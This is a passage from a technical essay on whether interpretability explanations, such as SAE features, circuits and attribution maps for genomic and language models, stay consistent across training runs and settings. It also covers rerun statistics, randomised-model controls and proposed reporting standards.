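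Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs can perform similarly even when few of their features match closely. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, they compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Yet after 5 million tokens, the SAE's reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the reference's did.

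They also prove that an SAE trained on a random part of the data will approach the features of one trained on all of it, as the data grow, under four conditions:

1. Both SAEs have the same design and training objective.
2. Both samples become representative of the same activations.
3. Training comes close to the best possible solution.
4. All the best solutions have the same features, apart from their order.

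More data can help with the second and third conditions, but not with the fourth. The earlier example of three features in a plane fails the fourth. The rise from 2% to 29% shows that much of the early mismatch was temporary, but not how much ambiguity would remain with unlimited data.

Comparing overall scores is only a rough version of the functional test, because two SAEs with similar scores could each miss a different tenth of the activations. A stricter version would estimate the matching subspace from each SAE, remove each estimate separately from the language model's activations, and compare how the model's predictions change word by word.

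The functional test for attribution maps is to change the DNA letters on which two maps disagree and compare the networks' predictions. Two networks that differ only by a term equal to zero for all real DNA would make the same predictions in this test, even if their saliency maps were very different. Attribution maps alone therefore cannot establish that two networks use different mechanisms, nor, as the capped two-motif model showed, that they use the same one.

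Two circuits with few edges in common may both be incomplete descriptions of a model with backup routes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a study of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters that found several pathways writing the answer at the same time. Researchers can check for a backup by disabling one circuit in the full model and seeing whether the other still performs the task. The paper also cites a study in which the circuit for the indirect-object task kept all its components on new kinds of prompt and only gained edges. The algorithm proposed for that circuit should have failed on those prompts, so researchers had found the right components but had not fully explained what those components did.

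### Different computations

The most direct evidence that two models compute different things is an input on which they behave differently. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test that can find such inputs:

- **Stratified:** compare performance on different subgroups, such as DNA sequences rich and poor in G and C.
- **Shifted:** use data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as measurements from another laboratory.
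- **Contrastive:** change one thing about an input and see how the prediction responds.

Contrastive tests are the best suited to attribution maps. Two training runs will almost always differ on some input, and the difference may have nothing to do with their maps. But if one map highlights a site that the other does not, a researcher can mutate that site. The maps have identified a real difference between the networks if the prediction drops in one and stays the same in the other, but not if it drops equally in both.

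*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) gives an example from software that chooses a series of actions. The paper uses formal verification to confirm that several decision policies behaved identically in their original environment, so ordinary testing there could not have distinguished them. However, saliency methods gave the policies different attributions, and the policies behaved differently when the environment changed.

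One model can also use different computations for different versions of a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers found a circuit for each version and tested it on the others. They compared 136 pairs of versions:

| Did the circuits work on each other's version? | Median Jaccard similarity of their edges |
|---|---|
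| In both directions | 0.54 |
| In one direction | 0.55 |
| In neither direction | 0.45 |

Edge overlap hardly distinguishes the three groups, so it is a poor substitute for testing the circuit on the other version. Failure there is convincing only if the circuit also works on new prompts from its own version, because otherwise it may simply be a bad circuit.

Searching for an input that reveals a difference would fail for the Clock and Pizza networks if researchers looked only at the final answers. With long DNA sequences or ordinary text, nobody can try every input, so failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. Two models could even give identical outputs on every input but compute them by different steps, and researchers would then have to alter the models' internals to tell them apart.

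### Sorting the cases

The next table applies these tests to the evidence from the earlier sections. It splits some cases into parts and adds Basenji2 and the arithmetic networks, for which the evidence is clearer.

| Case | Most relevant evidence | Best reading |
|---|---|---|
| 390 DNA classifiers | Map quality differs, but nobody compared the networks on mutations chosen from their maps | Undecided |
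| Transcription-factor models | Maps and recovered motifs differ, without such a comparison | Undecided |
| DEGU's ordinary networks | Maps vary between seeds, without such a comparison | Undecided |
| Height predictors, retrained | Attribution scores vary between runs | Undecided |
| Several attribution methods on one network | The network is fixed | Different descriptions, plus noise in methods that use random samples |
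| Five copies of Basenji2 | They disagree about the direction of 55% of variants' effects | Different computations, at least in their results |
| Retrained SAEs | The language model is fixed, and unstable features share subspaces | Different descriptions, at least in part |
| Circuits from new prompts of the same template | A better edge score increases the overlap | Partly noise |
| Circuits from different templates | A circuit for one template can fail on another | Different computations within one model |
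| Retrained language models | Predictions differ, especially for rare tokens | Different results; whether the algorithms differ is undecided |
| Clock and Pizza networks | Confidence differs as the two formulas predict | Different computations at that level of detail |

The undecided genomic cases would be fairly easy to settle. Researchers could take pairs of the trained networks, find the sites where their maps disagree most, and compare the predictions after mutating those sites. As a control, they should also mutate sites where the maps agree. All of this can be done on a computer, although only laboratory experiments could show which network describes the cell correctly.

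Opposite predictions prove that the copies of Basenji2 compute different functions. But the copies mostly disagreed about variants with small predicted effects, so they could rely on the same motifs and differ only in how they weigh small changes to those motifs.

### Why averaging works better for maps than for features

Breiman suggested combining many competing models as one possible remedy for the Rashomon effect, and averaging attribution maps follows the same idea. Averaging works because every map scores the same input positions. Position 60 is the same letter of DNA for every network, so its ten scores can be averaged.

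Neurons have no such shared positions. Take a network with two hidden neurons that computes the absolute value of x:

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

Suppose a network computes |x| using two neurons with input weights (1, −1). A second network with the neurons in the opposite order has weights (−1, 1) and computes the same function. Averaging the two networks' weights gives (0, 0), and the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. Averaging their predictions still gives |x|, because both predictions are for the same x.

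Paulo and Belrose also point out that multiplying a ReLU neuron's input by a positive number and dividing its output by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. But SAEs fix the length of each feature's direction, so only the order of their features is arbitrary.

Researchers therefore have to match the parts before they can average them. This is easier for two SAEs trained on the same language model, because their features are directions in the same activation space. Two separately trained language models have different activation spaces, so dimension 12 of one has no particular relation to dimension 12 of the other. Researchers can still compare how the two models' neurons respond to the same text.

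A shared starting point can also make parts easier to match. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. They think other researchers' success in matching features between layers probably depended on the shared seed, so the matching may not work as well for SAEs with different seeds.

Matching does not help when a feature has no real counterpart. In the example with three features in a plane, the best one-to-one matching pairs each feature with one 60 degrees away. The average of each pair points halfway between the two features, in a direction that neither SAE learned. Averaging the SAEs' reconstructions, as Gadgil and colleagues do, avoids this problem but does not shorten the list of features.

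Circuits found in one fixed model are an intermediate case. Each edge can be identified across searches, so researchers can count how often it appears. But the most common edges may not form a working circuit. If half the searches find one of two backup routes and half find the other, a cut-off above 50% removes both routes, and a lower one keeps both without showing that either is enough. Méloux and colleagues suggest describing a distribution over possible circuits instead of looking for a single true one, which would preserve information about which edges occur together.

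Another approach is to make models' explanations comparable from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes fixing the list of concepts, how attribution is computed and what a concept's absence means. Separate training runs would still have different weights, but their attributions would refer to the same concepts and could be averaged.

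## How far a single interpretation can be trusted

How much a disagreement between explanations matters depends on what the explanations are for. A biologist uses a network to learn how cells read DNA, while an auditor wants to know what one particular model does, such as one a bank uses to decide on loans. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues call the first goal scientific inference and the second a model audit, and complain that researchers often confuse the two (*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, 2022).

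### Claims about the world and claims about one model

Suppose twenty networks are equally accurate, but ten rely on motif A and ten on motif B. A biologist can't conclude from any one of them that the cell uses A, because the data support B just as well. An auditor responsible for one of the networks can ignore the other nineteen, since nobody is using them. But for both the biologist and the auditor, a finding that changes with the interpretation tool's random seed or the sample of example inputs partly reflects the tool or the sample.

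The appropriate attribution method can also depend on the goal. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two kinds of Shapley value. The interventional kind changes some inputs while ignoring their correlations with the others, so an input the model doesn't use gets no credit. The observational kind accounts for what the known inputs reveal about the unknown ones, so an unused input can get credit for being correlated with a used one.

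In the example with motifs A and B, suppose that half the sequences have both motifs and half have neither. The average output of Model 1, which uses only A, is 0.5. Learning that A is present raises the expected output to 1, and so does learning that B is present, because B never occurs without A. For a sequence with both motifs, the two kinds of Shapley value are:

| Model | Interventional (A, B) | Observational (A, B) |
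|---|---|---|
| Model 1: a | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Model 2: b | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Model 3: (a + b)/2 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

The observational values remove the disagreement between the models. That suits the biologist, because the data support A and B equally, but it would mislead someone auditing Model 1, which doesn't respond to B.

Chen and colleagues saw the same trade-off in larger tests. In a model of loan defaults, they replaced each applicant's most important features with averages. The predicted risk fell much further when they ranked the features by interventional values than by observational values. They also simulated patients' responses to a drug using the activity of 40 out of 1,000 genes. Observational values recovered more of those 40 genes from a model that tends to use one gene from each correlated group.

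### Would two auditors agree?

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document "the general logic of the AI system". *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether two competent analysts would write the same description of one fixed model, GPT-2 small, on the indirect-object task. Mahale ran the search for circuits under thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published software. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers mattered most and how widely the circuit was spread.

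Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) placed it in the late layers. Mahale proposes that a provider should file a claim only if enough of the defensible settings support it. Even a lenient standard of 80% would rule out every statement here.

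The 73.2% figure partly reflects differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale dropped size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. About a third of the statements came from ten-edge circuits, and the smallest circuits were right on only about half the prompts. An auditor who required faithful circuits would have rejected many of these before comparing them.

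Pairs that shared an evaluation metric disagreed less often (59.4%). Pairs that shared the seed used to choose the prompts disagreed almost as often as before (73.1%). An analyst who resampled the prompts but kept every other setting would therefore probably have missed most of the disagreement. Mahale studied one model and one task, so the percentages may not hold for other models or tasks.

### What repeated runs can show

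Suppose a biologist finds motif A in one network's attribution maps, writes down exactly what would count as finding it again, and retrains the network k times. If the finding has a chance p of recurring in each new run, it will recur in all k runs with probability p^k. The one-sided 95% lower bound on p is the value for which a perfect record would happen only 5% of the time:

$$p^k = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/k}$$

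| Reruns, all with the finding | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on the chance of recurring | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Three matching reruns are therefore compatible with a finding that appears in little more than a third of runs. For larger k, the lower bound on that share is roughly 1 − 3/k if all k reruns match. With ten reruns, a single failure reduces the bound from 0.74 to 0.61.

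The calculation only works if the biologist chooses the finding before looking at the reruns, and the network the finding came from doesn't count as a rerun. Suppose 100 patterns each have a 50% chance of appearing in a run. With three reruns, about 12 of the patterns will appear in all of them by luck, and someone who picks those 12 afterwards will greatly overestimate how stable they are.

The runs also have to be independent in whatever the claim is about. Twenty SAEs trained on one language model count as twenty runs for a claim about what SAEs find in that model, but as only one run for a claim about language models trained in a certain way. DEGU's ten students had the same teachers, so they don't count as ten independent runs for a claim about the genome.

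### Recurrence is not truth

Even an unlimited number of reruns would reveal only some of the possible errors. Let g be whatever the biologist wants to learn from a model, m the best possible model, and m̂ the one that training produces. Freiesleben and colleagues split the expected squared error of g into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g(m)-g(\hat m))^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(g(m)-\mathbb{E}[g(\hat m)]\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}[g(\hat m)]}_{\text{variance}}$$

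Retraining on fresh data shows the variance. It can't show the bias, because every run has the same one.

Freiesleben and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the mathematics grades of students in Portugal, then asked how these grades depend on grades in Portuguese. The confidence band was narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 out of 20, and wide outside that range, where there were few students. But the band is valid only if training is unbiased, meaning that the average over many training sets gives the best possible model. They call this a strong assumption that nobody can test. Even the best possible model would show only how the grades are associated, not whether better Portuguese improves a student's mathematics.

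Reruns are good at removing noise but can fail to remove shortcuts. Suppose a biologist has 100 candidate motifs, of which 40 are real, 20 reflect a shortcut in the training data and 40 are noise. Each real motif or shortcut appears in 95% of runs, and each noise motif in 20%. Keeping only candidates that appear in all five of five reruns leaves about 31 real motifs, 15 shortcuts and almost no noise. The share of real motifs rises from 40% to 67%, but more reruns will not raise it further. Letter composition at SP1 and TBP sites could be such a shortcut.

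Predictions of how small molecules fit into proteins suggest how strongly errors can cluster. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) examined sets of 25 predictions from each of seven models. On average, 74.6% of the sets were entirely right or entirely wrong. If each prediction had an independent 50% chance of being right, this would happen about once in 17 million sets. Some molecules are harder to place, so a model's predictions for them tend to fail together. However, 25 wrong predictions can all be different, so an entirely wrong set does not always look like agreement.

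Changing the model's design can be more informative than changing its seed. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) reports that one language model may repeatedly write programs with the same mistake, while other models often don't make it. But genomic networks of different designs would still share any bias in the laboratory data they all learn from.

The interpretation method can also produce a recurring pattern by itself. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found "responses" in the salmon's brain because the analysis did not correct for the large number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on the language model BERT with random weights. The analysis found activations that seemed to track whether film reviews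 were positive or negative. Another random network would probably give a similar result, so the finding could keep recurring in networks that were never trained.

As a remedy, it proposes running the same analysis on randomised copies of the model. If the real model's result is stronger than the results from all B copies, the p-value is 1/(B + 1). With 20 copies this is 1/21, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Passing this test rules out an artefact that also appears in random networks, but not a shortcut the real network learned.

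### Other kinds of evidence

An auditor can get independent support for an interpretation by intervening on the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues recommend three tests for a set of components that supposedly produces a behaviour (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Disabling the set should damage the behaviour, keeping only the set should preserve it, and other behaviours should change much less. Researchers should compare the first two results with those for random sets of the same size, since disabling enough of any model will damage something.

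These tests can establish that the model uses the components, but not whether the cell works the same way. Planting motifs in synthetic DNA doesn't establish that either, but it does show whether a method can find a motif when one is there. There is little reason to trust a method on real DNA if it fails on easy synthetic DNA, and even one that succeeds may still fail on real DNA, where motifs overlap and the background is not random.

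New laboratory experiments test the biological claim itself, provided researchers don't test only the most promising sites. Zhou and colleagues, who surveyed interpretation methods in genomics, recommend sampling sites from the whole range of attribution scores, registering the selection before the experiment, and publishing the failures. They also recommend including known functional sites that the method scored as unimportant, because otherwise the experiment can reveal sites the method wrongly flagged but not those it missed.

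An explanation gains further support if it correctly predicts what the model will do on an unusual input, such as a sequence with A alone in the two-motif example. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how much more often people correctly predict the model's behaviour on new inputs with the explanation than without it, so a persuasive explanation that doesn't improve their predictions scores zero.

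### Models that nobody will retrain

For the largest language models, outsiders have one set of weights, and even the developer is unlikely to repeat the training just to check an explanation. An auditor may not need a second model, but anyone who wants to generalise to future models does. Several cheaper checks remain:

| Check | What it can expose | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the SAE, or repeat the search from a new seed | Dependence on the tool's random start | Biases that every copy of the tool shares |
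| Resample or reword the prompts | Dependence on particular examples | Kinds of prompt that nobody included |
| Use several methods or settings | Quirks of one method | Assumptions that all the methods share |
| Compare neighbouring checkpoints | Dependence on exactly when training stopped | Whether a new run would learn the same mechanism |
| Analyse randomised copies | Patterns that the method finds in almost any network | Which of several better explanations is right |

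Checkpoints are a weak substitute for retraining, because each starts from the weights of the one before. When neighbouring checkpoints have different explanations, the model itself may have changed between them.

Agreement across the tool's seeds can also be easy to achieve. In the circuits that Anani and colleagues certified for image networks, the Jaccard similarity between any two of 40 runs was above 0.95, even for the ten least stable of 100 image classes. But each run took a vote over 1,000 searches on the same images. With that many searches, the random error in a component's share of the votes is at most about 1.6 percentage points, so high agreement was likely. The result shows that enough computation can remove this source of randomness, but not that new images would give the same circuit.

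Settings deserve a systematic check, because some of them change what the analysis measures. Méloux and colleagues added random noise to prompts for GPT-2 small, at strengths from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the strength of the noise, and the similarity between circuits varied most at about 0.2. The parts of a model that respond to weak noise may differ from those that respond to strong noise. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of strengths rather than just one.

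No set of prompts covers every way of asking a question. Wu and colleagues found different circuits for different sentence patterns, and they doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task that people can phrase in endless ways. An auditor can still make a narrower claim and state which prompts it covers.

### Proposed reporting standards

In genomics, Zhou and colleagues propose seven guidelines, grouped by effort. As a minimum, researchers should:

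- apply at least three different kinds of interpretation method;
- compare the results with random scores and shuffled sequences;
- fix numerical criteria before looking at the explanations;
- report results for all test sequences, not just a few good examples.

Researchers who can put in more effort should also run faithfulness tests and check different types of sequence. The most demanding guideline covers laboratory experiments. If the methods strongly disagree or do no better than chance, Zhou and colleagues advise stopping, because the explanations are probably unreliable. This advice seems too strict when the methods measure different things.

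None of the seven guidelines requires retraining the network, which is a serious gap for claims about biology. Three methods applied to one network could all correctly show that it relies on A, and the biologist would never learn that a network from another training run relies on B.

For language models, Barez and colleagues propose reporting five properties of an explanation: whether its scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour it covers, how stable it is, whether the components are causally responsible, and whether people can use it. Stability includes agreement across seeds, settings and paraphrases. For paraphrases, they suggest measuring the effect s of disabling a component on each version of a prompt and computing

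$$1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

The score is 1 only if the effect is the same for every version. With two versions, effects of 0.5 and 0.3 give a score of 0.94, while effects of 0.5 and −0.3 give 0.06.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state what they are explaining, how uncertain the result is, how it compares with results from randomised models and how far the claim extends. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them instead of just one. Méloux and colleagues similarly propose reporting how stable a circuit is when the prompts are resampled.

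Standards for individual papers don't help much if nobody hears about failed replications. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticism at any time. Experts would turn the practices that work into guidelines. Lan and colleagues also want to track which arguments each claim depends on, so that readers could see which other claims are in doubt when one result fails.

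### The case against requiring consistency

The most obvious objection is that ten training runs take about ten times as much compute as one, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that measuring all five properties could require too many resources to be practical in large studies. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many useful checks need no retraining. Researchers can reuse stored activations when they resample the inputs, and some randomised comparisons need only a single pass through the model.

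A few runs may also be enough for some purposes. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) ranked sequences by the uncertainty of their predictions, once using five networks and once using ten. The two rankings put about 95% of pairs of sequences in the same order (Kendall's tau = 0.90). Some of that agreement was guaranteed because the five networks were among the ten. Attribution maps may need more runs than predictions do.

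Nobody has a theory of how similar two circuits should be, so any threshold for consistency would be hard to justify. A fixed threshold would also encourage researchers to choose methods that pass it, even unfaithful ones. For example, a method that ignored the network and always highlighted the middle of the sequence would be perfectly consistent. Consistency is therefore useful only alongside a test of faithfulness.

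A strict rule that keeps only the features found in every run would also discard rare features that are real. Suppose the language model uses a feature that an SAE has a 30% chance of finding in any one run. Over five runs, the chance of finding it at least once is 83%, but the chance of finding it every time is 0.2%, so researchers using the rule would almost certainly miss it. This problem is part of the wider debate over whether SAEs need to be consistent, and it matters for safety because a dangerous behaviour may be rare.

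Researchers can avoid much of this loss by setting a lower standard for investigating a feature than for making claims about it. One appearance is enough reason to investigate, but a claim needs support from interventions on the language model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses, from its framework.
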